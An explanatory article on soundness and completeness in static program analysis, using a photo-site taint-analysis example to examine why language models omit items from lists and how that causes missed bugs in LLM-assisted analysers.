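# Soundness and completeness in program analysis by language models: omitted items, unstable answers and what bug reports can claim

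## What soundness and completeness mean for a program analyser

Static program analysis examines a program's code, without running it, to find out how the program can behave. Compilers have relied on it since the early 1960s to produce faster programs. Programmers also use it to look for bugs. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) lists typical questions, such as whether an array access can fall outside the array or whether input from an untrusted user can reach the file system unchecked. A tool that answers such questions automatically is a static analyser. Until recently most static analysers applied fixed rules that people had written. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now do part of this work, and sometimes all of it.

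A program analysis is *sound* if it misses no bug of the kind it covers, and *complete* if it reports only real bugs. Some classical analyses come with a mathematical proof of soundness. A language model that reads code has no such proof, so it matters which part of the analysis the model does.

### Sources, sinks and guards in a small web service

Many security bugs let untrusted data reach an operation that should never receive it. On a walking club's photo site, for example, members can search the photos, write captions, upload files, and paste in a web address from which the site copies a picture. Each of these is a *source*, a place where untrusted data enters the program. The site also has six *sinks*, operations that are dangerous if untrusted data reaches them, such as a database query or a command that the server runs. A *flow* is a route that data takes from a source to a sink,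 through assignments and function calls.

A *guard* is a check or cleaning step on that route that makes the flow safe. The site has two. `escape_html` replaces the characters that a browser would read as part of a page's code. `clean_name` deletes every slash from a file name, so that an upload cannot land outside the photo folder. Four sources and six sinks make 24 possible pairs, of which the site's code connects six:

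| Flow | Source | Sink | Guard on the route | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search text | database query | none | access to the database |
| 2 | search text | results page | none | a script in another visitor's browser |
| 3 | caption | photo page | `escape_html` | nothing |
| 4 | file name | saving to disk | `clean_name` | nothing |
| 5 | file name | thumbnail command | `clean_name` | commands on the server |
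| 6 | import address | outgoing request | none | access to machines on the club's internal network |

Flows 1, 2, 5 and 6 are real bugs. Flow 5 is easy to misjudge because it passes through a guard, `clean_name`, which protects the disk but not the command line. The site puts the file name into a command line to make a thumbnail. `clean_name` lets semicolons through, and the server treats whatever follows a semicolon as a new command.

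The search for such flows is called taint analysis. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, uses a rule that lists patterns for sources, sinks and guards (its documentation calls guards "sanitizers"). It marks data from a source as tainted and reports each place where tainted data reaches a sink. It treats anything that matches a guard pattern as clean. So a single rule that lists both the disk and the command line as sinks, and `clean_name` as a guard, would drop flow 5 along with flow 4.

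### The definitions, and a trap in the vocabulary

For a program P, let B(P) be the set of real bugs of the kind that the analysis covers, and R(P) the set of bugs that it reports. Then:

- the analysis is sound on P if B(P) ⊆ R(P), so that every real bug is in the report;
- the analysis is complete on P if R(P) ⊆ B(P), so that everything in the report is a real bug.

Bugs in B but not in R are missed bugs, or false negatives. Reports in R but not in B are false alarms, or false positives. Recall is |B ∩ R| / |B|, the share of real bugs that the analysis reports. Precision is |B ∩ R| / |R|, the share of its reports that are real bugs.

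On the photo site, B contains flows 1, 2, 5 and 6. An analyser that ignores guards reports all six flows. It is sound here, with a recall of 100%, but two of its reports are false alarms, so its precision is 67%. An analyser that accepts any guard for any sink reports flows 1, 2 and 6. It is complete here, with a precision of 100%, but it misses flow 5, so its recall is 75%. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a tool that reports all 24 pairs is sound and a tool that reports nothing is complete.

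Some of the bug-finding literature swaps the meanings of the two words. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that people call a verification tool sound if it never misses an error, but an automated testing tool sound if every error it reports is genuine. Smaragdakis, in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, traces the confusion to a definition borrowed from logic, where a system is sound if all its claims are true. A verifier's claim is that code has no bugs, so a missed bug makes it unsound, whereas a bug detector's claim is that a bug exists, so a false alarm does. In Smaragdakis's summary, a sound verifier is a complete bug finder. The definitions above follow the verifier's convention, as does *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, which defines soundness as detecting all possible errors of a certain class.

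The everyday meaning of "complete" can also cause confusion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how language models treat the output of static analysers, says that analysers "trade completeness for precision" and explains in the next sentence that they miss many real bugs. This uses "completeness" in the sense of a complete list, but under the definitions here, missing items are a failure of *soundness*. For example, if a model listing the photo site's sinks leaves out the outgoing request, the report misses flow 6 but gains no false alarm.

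### Why no analyser can have both

An analyser that was sound and complete on every program P would always report exactly B(P). No analyser can do this and also finish on every program. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

Møller and Schwartzbach give a short proof for a single property, whether a variable always holds the same value, and their construction carries over to the photo site. We can take any program M that needs no input and have the site run M to the end before sending the database query of flow 1. If M halts, the search text reaches the query and the bug is real. If M runs forever, the site never sends the query and there is no bug. A sound and complete analyser that always finished would therefore decide, for any M, whether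 M halts. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this.

Møller and Schwartzbach show by a separate argument that no analyser can decide whether a program may fail, even if the analyser only has to handle programs that halt on every input. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a form of Rice's theorem for static analysers and verifiers themselves.

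An analyser that always finishes must therefore approximate, and its designers can choose on which side it errs. Over-approximation covers every execution the program can have, plus some it cannot. Suppose the photo site calls `clean_name` only when a certain setting is on, and the setting is always on. An over-approximating analyser that does not track the setting also follows the branch that skips `clean_name`, and reports flow 4 even though it cannot occur. Such an analyser misses nothing but can raise false alarms. Under-approximation, as in testing, covers only some of the program's real executions. A crash in a test is a real crash, but a test run without one is no evidence about inputs that nobody tried. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of a small C program full of pointer errors that stay hidden unless someone runs it with exactly 42 arguments.

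### Why industrial tools are unsound on purpose

Commercial analysers mostly do not choose over-approximation and accept the false alarms that come with it. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reported that every realistic whole-program analyser its authors knew of deliberately made unsound choices. Some language features are hard to bound in advance. JavaScript's `eval` function, for instance, runs a piece of text as code, and the text may not exist until the program runs. A sound analyser would have to assume that `eval` can do anything, which would make the rest of the analysis too vague to use and too large to compute. The typical analyser therefore treats `eval` as if it did nothing, unless it can work out the text beforehand.

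The manifesto coined the word *soundy* for an analysis that over-approximates most of a language but deliberately under-approximates a few features that specialists know well. It defended the practice but asked researchers to state which features they leave out and how often real programs use them. Knowing that an analysis is sound except for `eval` tells us little if nearly every large JavaScript program calls `eval`.

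Other gaps have more ordinary causes. GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, in the documentation for its analyser CodeQL, lists library functions whose source code is unavailable, function calls whose target is known only at run time, and several pointers to the same memory. Semgrep by default follows tainted data only within one function. If the photo site reads its search text in one function and builds the query in another, a default scan can miss flow 1.

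*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* measured the effects of such shortcuts in Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET platform, on code from six open-source projects. Clousot analysed 33% of the methods soundly. It made unsound assumptions in the others, and when the researchers ran the code, between 2% and 26% of the methods violated those assumptions. Full soundness, however, limits how much an analyser can report. Smaragdakis describes a Java analysis that gives an answer only where the answer is certain to cover every case, and it could bound the values of about 40% of the variables in realistic programs.

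Xie and colleagues treat soundness as a trade-off between missed bugs, computing time and the hours users spend on spurious warnings. They expected unsound tools to come first in almost every field and sound ones to follow where a single missed bug could be catastrophic.

### A guarantee and a measured recall

Soundness guarantees that B(P) ⊆ R(P) for *every* program P in a stated class, such as all C programs that avoid certain features. Measured recall is an average over the programs in a benchmark. A sound analyser has a recall of 100%, but an analyser with 100% recall on a benchmark is not necessarily sound. An analyser with 95% recall could still miss any one of the photo site's four bugs.

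A single counterexample disproves a guarantee, and NIST, the US standards institute, has tested analysers on that basis. Under its Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria, a tool's makers must claim that its findings are always correct, the tool must produce findings for most of a program, and one incorrect finding disqualifies it. This does not contradict Rice's theorem, because the tool need not produce findings for all of the code. Two analysers, Astrée and Frama-C with its Eva plug-in, satisfied the criteria. Where their output disagreed with the answer key of the Juliet 1.3 test suite, the key was often wrong, and the examiners found thousands of mistakes in it.

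Recall figures vary much more. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) describes a NIST exercise that ran static analysers on several code bases between 2018 and 2023. The tools had lower recall on convoluted C code than on simpler Java code, and on intricate buffer errors than on simple initialisation errors. Their recall also differed between bugs the organisers had planted and bugs already in the code, so recall measured with planted bugs may not match recall on existing ones. The report advises prospective users to try a tool on their own code first.

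The same engine can also have very different recall depending on the rules it is given. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested Semgrep and CodeQL on 217 published vulnerabilities in software that runs AI agents on a user's own machine. Adding rules written for this kind of software raised Semgrep's recall from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%, with no change to the algorithms that trace data. Similarly, a proof about such an algorithm covers only the bugs that the supplied sources and sinks describe, so it does not cover a sink that nobody listed.

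### Four jobs for a language model

Language models enter program analysis at different points, and the damage a wrong answer can do depends on the point.

The simplest way to use a language model as an analyser is to put the photo site's source into a prompt and ask for its vulnerabilities. This guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, so the model can miss real bugs and report false ones. Wei, Zhang and Urban (2025), in *Hallucination-Resilient LLM-Driven Sound and Tunable Static Analysis*, observe that a programmer can at least test code that a model has written, but no general method can check a model's analysis of code, because the check is as undecidable as the analysis. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, add practical weaknesses. A model may fail to use a fact because of its position in a long prompt. A single long answer also doesn't record which claims the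 evidence supported, or provide a way to reopen an early question when a later discovery changes it. However, a model can draw on documentation and security advisories, which a conventional analyser cannot consult. For questions that depend on such material, Mitchell and Wang propose that the model judge many small claims one at a time while a surrounding program records the judgments. Wei and colleagues want to keep soundness, so they don't let the model make any decision that correctness depends on, and some analysers do stay sound with a model inside.

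A model can also supply facts to a conventional analyser. For Java programs, the system IRIS has a model infer which functions are sources and sinks, and CodeQL then computes the flows between them. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Contemporary Survey of Large Language Model Assisted Program Analysis*, also list SLFHunter, in which a model identifies sinks in the firmware of embedded devices. KNighter has a model write whole checkers from past bug fixes. Soundness is most at risk here, because the analyser searches only for what the model named. If the model omits the search text from its sources, the analyser misses both flow 1 and flow 2. A wrongly added source or sink can produce false alarms and so reduce completeness. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) criticises the whole approach for assuming that patterns can describe bugs well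 enough, when many vulnerabilities come from semantic flaws that patterns cannot fully capture.

A model acting as a judge receives an analyser's warnings and decides which to keep. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026), a paper on bugs in deep-learning software, counts LLift among the early systems of this type. LLift sorts through reports on the Linux kernel that a static analyser could not resolve. Such filters are useful because false alarms are a main reason developers abandon static analysers. Removing warnings may raise precision, but it cannot recover bugs the analyser missed. Each wrong dismissal also removes a real bug from the report, which puts the underlying analyser's soundness at risk. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested this risk in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), using 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, 40 of which were confirmed bugs. Filters that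 left the final decision to the model GPT-5.5 dismissed between 11 and 18 of the 40. On the photo site, a judge is likely to wrongly dismiss flow 5 after seeing `clean_name` on the route and concluding that the name is clean.

Finally, a model can audit a whole repository as an agent, using software that lets it search and open files and run tools. *Antares* (2026) contrasts this with the older practice of classifying fixed snippets in one pass, which fails when the evidence for a bug lies in several files. But because the agent chooses what to read, it can lose soundness in a new way, by missing bugs in files it never opened. It may also lose completeness by reporting bugs that don't exist, although an agent that produces a *witness*, such as an input that triggers the bug, can show that the individual finding is real.

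Benchmark results show both losses. *VulnAgent-R2* (2026) divides an audit among several agents, one of which, the sceptic, looks for guards that would make a suspected flow safe. On the vulnerability benchmark PrimeVul, it reached a precision of 40.2% and a recall of 37.0%. A stricter reporting threshold raised precision to 56.1% and cut recall to 21.4%. Annotators reviewed 260 of the system's errors and traced 23.8% to missing assumptions about how the program is built and run, 21.9% to the unstated behaviour of helper functions, and 18.1% to ambiguous labels in the benchmarks.

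## Why a language model leaves items out of a list

Several of these jobs begin with the model writing a list, such as the photo site's sinks for an analyser or every vulnerability in a file for a human reader. If the model leaves out the outgoing request, and flow 6 with it, the remaining entries are still correct and the list looks complete. One cause of such omissions is how language models produce text.

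### One item at a time, until the model stops

A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far, and picks one. Ending the answer is one of the options. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, write the probability of a list with the items e₁ to eₖ as a product:

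p(list) = p(e₁) × p(e₂ | e₁) × … × p(eₖ | e₁, …, eₖ₋₁) × p(stop | e₁, …, eₖ)

Every factor also depends on the prompt. The first k factors correspond to choices of what to write next, and the last corresponds to the choice to stop. No factor corresponds to a candidate that the model has not written. The site's code is in the prompt, so the model can draw on any part of it at any step, but no step requires a decision about the outgoing request. A conventional program that lists sinks, by contrast, goes through every function call in the code, tests each one, and stops when it runs out of calls.

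Even a small chance of stopping early after each item can leave a long list incomplete. Suppose a list should have 20 items, and the model's only possible mistake is stopping too early, with a 3% chance after each item before the last. It then produces the whole list with probability 0.97¹⁹, or about 56%. Average recall is higher, about 76%, because a list that stops early still contains its first items. With 100 items, the chance of a whole list falls to about 5%. An analysis that relies on the list for its soundness needs every item, so fairly good average recall does not help it much.

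A real model's chance of stopping early varies, and for easy lists it can be tiny. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) had two small models list between one and ten records, each a city and a score, from passages of about 10,000 tokens. Qwen3-8B wrote every pair exactly once, in order and with the right total, in 297 of 300 cases. Even if early stopping caused all three failures, the chance per item would be only about 0.2%. Gemma-4-E4B did so in 229 of 300 cases. But these records all look alike, and recognising one takes no judgement. The photo site's sinks include a database query and a web page, which have little in common on the surface.

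Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, argue that models would omit items even with unlimited room to write, because a free-form list gives them no criterion for when it is complete. They asked models to list the sensors, actuators and similar components in technical systems described in patents. One prompt found 65.6% of the components on average. Merging the answers to four differently worded prompts, each asking for the full list, raised recall to 92.1%, so many omissions from a single answer were due to chance. Chance does not explain all of them, because four prompts would have found 98.6% if every component had the same independent 65.6% probability of appearing in each answer.

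### Three ways to lose an item

The model can leave the outgoing request out of its list of sinks in three ways. It may miss the line of code that sends the request. It may identify the line as dangerous but still omit it from the list. Or it may wrongly classify fetching a picture as harmless.

Asking the model directly about the omitted line separates some causes of the omission. If the model calls the line harmless, its judgement is at fault. If it calls the line dangerous, it had the necessary knowledge but lost the item while writing the list. Even then, the answer doesn't show whether the model had noticed the line earlier, because the question draws attention to it.

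Models' internal activity gives some evidence that a model can hold information that never reaches its answer. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) asked models how many items a bracketed list contained, without letting them reason first. When the answer was wrong, the researchers could often still read the right number from the model's internal activity. Making the model write out the items removed this gap between the internal number and the answer. The effect was clearest in the Qwen and Gemma models and weaker in OLMo and Llama. The experiment tested counting, so it is only an analogy for a model noticing a sink but failing to list it.

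It is harder to show that a model never noticed something. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave models the file that contained a known bug, so failures could not be explained by an agent never opening it. Several bugs were still hard to find, including ones in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems and the video software FFmpeg, while a FreeBSD bug could be found in a few repeated runs. The models may have overlooked the faulty code, or they may have read it and judged it safe.

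A model can leave out even an obvious item because it misjudges it. *Two Kinds of Recall* (Goldberg, 2023) collected 5,000 Wikipedia sentences that matched a grammatical pattern for "someone was educated at some school" and asked a question-answering model, one sentence at a time, who was educated. The model classified 611 of the sentences as containing no answer, including "Evans was educated at Haverford College." Each question concerned one short sentence, so neither early stopping nor a long text can explain these failures. A stronger model from the GPT-3 family, text-davinci-003, failed on only 2 of 100 sentences.

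Goldberg concludes that recall involves both diversity, which means recognising the many forms an item can take, and exhaustiveness, which means finding every instance of a known form. Learned models are good at diversity, but fixed patterns are better at exhaustiveness. The same distinction applies to bug-finding. A Semgrep rule for a dangerous function reports every call that matches the pattern but misses the same danger in an unfamiliar form. A language model may recognise the unfamiliar form but skip a plain instance.

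### Judging items and listing them

Chen and colleagues compared how well language models recognise the members of a set with how well they list them. They used sets whose correct members they knew. Each model had to list a whole set in one go and, separately, answer yes-or-no questions about single candidates. In the main experiments, the models answered without first working through the problem in writing.

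The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a list L and a correct set S, F1 = 2|L ∩ S| / (|L| + |S|). A list with five of the six correct sinks and no extras would score 10/11, or 0.91. The ranges below cover four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

| What the model had to produce | Where the right answers came from | F1 when judging | F1 when listing |
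|---|---|---|---|
| words, out of 15 in the prompt, that fit a rule such as "contains a double letter" | a program applying the rule | 0.60–0.77 | 0.26–0.48 |
| integers, out of a list in the prompt, that fit a rule such as "divisible by 3" | a program applying the rule | 0.94–1.00 | 0.66–0.79 |
| the set of correct programs for a coding task | a large suite of existing tests | 0.74–0.90 | 0.31–0.59 |
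| English words with a given meaning | the dictionary database WordNet | 0.33–0.79 | 0.15–0.25 |

In the coding task, infinitely many programs can solve a problem correctly, so a model cannot list them all. Instead, it wrote a suite of tests, and the programs that passed counted as its set. The researchers ran these suites on 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect solutions to 164 programming problems. The synonym results are the least reliable of the four because WordNet leaves out some synonyms, and the scoring counts these as mistakes when a model lists them.

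The word lists give the cleanest evidence because every candidate is in the prompt, the rule is simple and the right answer is certain, so a model needs no outside knowledge. Larger models did better at both judging and listing, but the gap between the two was still 0.29 for the largest model, compared with 0.34 for the smallest.

Early stopping explains only part of that gap. In a side experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the correct lists averaged 4.89 words and the model's lists averaged 5.49. Lists from a version of the model without training to follow instructions averaged 8.50 words and were no more accurate. These lists were long enough, but they included wrong words and left out correct ones.

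Chen and colleagues also caution that the gap is an upper bound on the loss in accuracy from building a set, because it includes losses from labelling many candidates in one answer and from formatting the result. To test the effect of formatting, they had models fill in a form with "true" or "false" beside every word, so the models did not have to decide when to stop or which words to copy. F1 rose by 0.09, 0.02 and 0.13 for the three smaller models but stayed 0.23 to 0.30 below their scores on single questions. Copying was a serious problem only for the smallest model, as 42% of the words it listed were not in the prompt.

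Another comparison separates the cost of labelling from the cost of listing:

| Qwen2.5 model | Free list | A yes or no for every word, in one answer | A separate question for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 14 billion | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 72 billion | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The smaller models lost much of their accuracy when they had to judge many words at once. The largest model lost less, and it recovered nearly all of that loss when the format required a decision on every word. This is the study's best support for the idea that models omit items because nothing makes them consider each candidate.

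Merging 16 lists from the largest model raised recall from 54% to 84%, still below the roughly 98% reached with separate questions. If each omission had been independent, a handful of lists would have covered nearly everything.

### When a rule or more reasoning closes the gap

The models did almost perfectly when they could write the rule as a program. Chen and colleagues asked for a short Python function that accepts exactly the words that fit, then ran the function on the same lists. All three models tested scored an F1 of 0.98 or higher, which was better than their answers to single questions. The smallest model could state the rule but could not reliably apply it in one pass.

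However, the prompt had already supplied the rule, so the models only had to translate it. Some sinks also have a compact rule, such as "every call to this database function". When such a rule exists, a program can make the list instead of the model. But for "every operation that would be dangerous with untrusted data", a model has to work out from the code which operations are covered.

Reasoning before answering can have the same effect. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, two commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.67 when listing words and 0.93 when judging them, while Opus 4.8 scored 0.88 and 0.96. With a low reasoning setting, their listing scores rose to 0.98 and 0.96. The gap between listing and judging fell to within the margin of error for GPT-5.1 and to 0.035 for Opus 4.8, probably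 because a model can use its written reasoning to check the words one by one.

Reasoning was less reliable for test suites. On 80 coding tasks, it raised the F1 of Opus 4.8's suites from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the model's 0.96 for judging programs. GPT-5.1's score fell from 0.56 to 0.48, a drop small enough to be chance. So the results for immediate answers apply mainly to cheap, high-volume uses in which a model doesn't reason. Reasoning reliably fixes the problem only where the model has a rule to follow.

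The test suites also accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct programs from the pool, mostly because the models had worked out the wrong expected results or invented requirements. For a task that involved separating groups of brackets, the model's tests required an error message for malformed input, which the task never mentioned. Of the 164 suites by the 14-billion-parameter model, 115 ran properly but rejected the official solution for failing a check. A better stopping rule would not have recovered these correct programs, because they were left out by incorrect tests.

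Models also omit items when they list from memory, which matters when an analyser asks for the dangerous functions in a well-known library. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, without access to documents, on 1,094 questions about obscure facts for which reputable sources give different answers, such as Mother Teresa's birth date. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of the questions and only some of them to another 45.3%. Reasoning and larger models reduced the problem but didn't solve it. Models were more likely to give the less common answer when it was mentioned more often in the web documents that the researchers examined. If the same is true of code libraries, a model will be most likely to omit the functions that are rarely discussed.

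### Several flaws in one file

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, looked for the same weakness in security reviews. They had a model plant 1, 3, 5 or 9 flaws in source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens. Five other runs of the experiment, one for each tested model, then asked for every type of flaw in the file, out of 25 common types. All five models are old by now. The strongest overall was Llama-3.3-70B:

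| Flaws planted per file | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in C | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| C files with exactly the right list | 94% | 34% | 16% | 5% |
| Recall in Python | 51% | 40% | 51% | 59% |

In C, the model found an average of 0.9, 1.9, 2.7 and 4.2 flaws per file as the number of flaws present increased, so its lists grew more slowly than the number of flaws. A fixed chance of stopping does not reproduce these figures, because if early stopping caused all the additional misses, the chance per item would have to be about 39% in files with three flaws and 20% in files with nine. C++ and JavaScript showed broadly similar declines.

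The pattern was often reversed in Python files. Recall fell as the number of flaws rose from one to three, then rose again, and Llama-3.3-70B did best on the files with nine. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that having several flaws together may make the model more likely to report them. If the model just stopped after a few items, recall would not rise again.

The benchmark also has serious weaknesses:

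- Qwen2.5-32B planted the flaws and was one of the models tested. The answer key assumes that every requested flaw really went in. If a request for nine subtle flaws produced only six, the other three would count as misses, and this problem probably grows with the number requested.
- The abstract gives the size of the dataset as 40,000 files, while the description of the method arrives at roughly 16,000.
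- The rows for Mistral-Small-3.2-24B are identical in C and Python, down to the last digit, so at least one set must be an error.
- The text gives Qwen2.5-72B a recall of 24% on C files with nine flaws, and the table gives 39%.
- Models had to name types of flaw without locating them, so a correct guess earned full credit.
- Precision was at or near 100% in almost every row. That is surprising, because the original files came from GitHub and nobody had checked them for existing flaws.

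The decline in C fits the controlled word-list experiments, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

### Long code and late positions

The amount of code around a bug and the bug's position in the file also affect whether a model reports it. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) examined more than 750 real vulnerabilities and, in a separate experiment, moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. Models such as ChatGPT tended to miss flaws near the end of long files, whereas earlier studies of long texts had mostly found that models overlook the middle. Because the vulnerable lines stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of position, at least for the models of early 2025.

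*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, seems to contradict this. It found no significant effect of position, and models detected vulnerabilities more easily in longer functions. But it measured position within single functions, where a longer function may include more of the evidence, while a whole file adds a lot of unrelated code.

Agents also have trouble with long files. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), the vulnerabilities that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they detected. File length had little effect on IRIS, in which a model supplies sources and sinks to CodeQL, or on InferROI, a similar system. Both first use conventional analysis to reduce the code to a compact form. Longer files may also contain harder bugs, so this comparison cannot show that length alone caused the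 misses.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on published vulnerabilities that AI systems had discovered, and counted a bug as found if a model identified it in any of four attempts. With supporting context, recall ranged from 71% to 100% across models for JavaScript, from 50% to 73% for PHP, and from 16% to 62% for C. Models missed more bugs in larger source code, even among the C bugs alone. Eleven vulnerabilities, nine of them in C, were missed by every model, so running more models of this kind would not have completed the list.

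Recall is hard to measure on real code because nobody has the full list of bugs. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 current model configurations twice each and pooled their results into 265 distinct security bugs. That total is a minimum, since it leaves out any bugs that all 48 runs missed.

### Why reviewers catch extras more easily than omissions

An obvious remedy is to have a second model review the list. Chen and colleagues tested this on 240 lists of synonyms. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added and some had two correct words removed. The reviewing model could propose removing or adding words.

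| Reviewing model | Planted extras caught | Planted omissions caught | Unneeded additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model found more of the missing words, but it also added far more words that did not belong. GPT-5.1 showed the same tendency when it reviewed the word lists with all 15 candidates and the rule in view. It caught 94% of the extra words and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed removals for 64% of the correct lists and additions for 54%. Its detection rate therefore exceeded its false alarm rate by 30 percentage points for extra words and 9 for missing words, and the 9-point difference could be due to chance.

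Extra items in a list are easier to catch than missing ones, partly for reasons that apply to any reviewer. A reviewer can check an extra item directly, but has to think of a missing item before checking it. Suppose a photo site's code has 300 function calls and the list names five of them as sinks. A reviewer who never misjudges a call could check the list by examining those five. To confirm that nothing is missing, the same reviewer would have to examine the other 295 calls or know in advance how many sinks there are. Knowing the total would show whether any sinks were missing, but not which calls they were.

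A reviewer who only removes entries can therefore improve precision but not recall, however many times they review the list. Similarly, filtering an analyser's warnings cannot recover bugs the analyser missed.

Language models have trouble spotting omissions even when they can compare a text with the original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) deleted lines from poems, number sequences and GitHub code changes, then showed models both versions and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the models tested, reached an F1 of 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted unrelated lines instead, all three models given that task scored at least 86% on code.

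Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism by which a model finds relevant text. At each step, attention compares a "query", which represents the information needed, with a "key" computed for every token in the prompt. A deleted line has no tokens, so it has no key. Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a placeholder also marks where the line was missing. In an ordinary review, nobody knows where to put the placeholders.

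*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in medicine. Models were given transcripts of consultations along with clinical notes, some of which had one error. The study measured how often a model scored the note with the error below the correct version, where chance would give 0.5. Across eight reviewer setups, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. These reviewers had reasoning switched off. Changing the wording or taking several votes made little difference.

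Human reviewers may not have the same bias. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors checked messages drafted by AI and caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and other errors, so they showed no particular tendency to miss omissions. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In code, omissions can be the main faults a reviewer needs to catch. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) examined 154 attempts by a coding agent running GPT-5.4 to fix reported problems in Python projects. Of the 101 faulty attempts, 76 left something out. One attempt was supposed to reject the number 1 where only true or false was allowed. It checked whether the value was in the pair (True, False), but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so 1 still passed. The line looks correct, and a reviewer who checks only what is written has no reason to look for the missing type check.

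Turning the search for omissions into a series of specific questions helped in the medical study. The reviewer first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method detected 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. Another version, which put the whole procedure into a single prompt, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, and the method depends on a model first writing a good list of facts.

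## How one missing item becomes a missed bug

A conventional analyser cannot detect that a list of sources or sinks is missing an entry. It searches for flows from the listed sources to the listed sinks and finishes without an error. Suppose a model names three of the photo site's four sources and five of its six sinks. The analyser then examines 3 × 5 = 15 of the 24 possible pairs, so the two omissions leave more than a third of the pairs unchecked.

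The number of bugs this hides depends on which entries are missing:

| Source left out | Sink left out | Bugs missed | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| caption | photo page | none | 100% |
| import address | database query | flows 1 and 6 | 50% |
| search text | outgoing request | flows 1, 2 and 6 | 25% |

Across all 24 ways to lose one source and one sink, the average is 62.5%, the same as the share of pairs examined. Each bug needs one particular source, which remains in three quarters of the cases, and one particular sink, which remains in five sixths, so both remain in 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8 of them. In the last row, an analyser that judged guards correctly would report only flow 5. That report would have a precision of 100% but would give no indication that three other bugs exist.

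### What the model lists in each system

*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) splits the work between CodeQL and a language model. CodeQL first collects the outside library functions that a Java project calls and the parameters of the project's own public functions. The model receives these in batches of 20 or 30 and returns the ones that act as sources or sinks for a given type of vulnerability. For a library function, the prompt contains little more than its name and signature, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the library in training. CodeQL then searches for flows from the sources to the sinks, and the model reviews each flow and drops those it classifies as harmless.

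Some bugs are missed because their source or sink is filtered out before the model labels any candidates. To limit the number of candidates, IRIS accepts a parameter of a public function as a possible source only if one of the project's unit tests calls that function directly. It also considers only the inputs of external functions as possible sinks. Even so, the 120 projects in the evaluation produced about 230,000 candidates, and GPT-4 labelled roughly 3.4% of them as sources and a similar share as sinks.

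Each of those projects had one known vulnerability. IRIS found 55 of the 120 with GPT-4, while CodeQL found 27 with its own lists. IRIS also found a new vulnerability in the data platform Alluxio. CodeQL had missed it because its list of sources lacked one function, which restores a database from an uploaded file. IRIS is not sound, and Li and colleagues name missing source and sink labels among the causes of its misses. They also cite missing labels for functions that pass tainted data along, although they write elsewhere in their appendix that the later stages don't use those labels. Other misses were unrelated to the model's lists. In one, the attacker's data determined whether the program shut down but never flowed into the shutdown call, so no list of sinks could have exposed the bug.

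*LLMDFA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the model write a script that lists the sources and sinks. The model is given a description of them and example programs in which they are marked, and it revises the script until the script finds exactly the marked items. The script then searches the rest of the code in the same way every time. Like any fixed pattern, it misses every instance of a kind of call that it doesn't cover. Passing the examples doesn't prevent this if none of them contains that kind of call.

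The model then answers yes-or-no questions about whether one value in a function can affect another, and LLMDFA joins the "yes" answers into routes from source to sink. A single wrong "no" makes LLMDFA miss every route that depends on the connection between those two values. With GPT-3.5, LLMDFA's recall on small artificial programs was 92% for both division by zero and script injection, and 78% for command injection. On real Android malware, recall was 60%.

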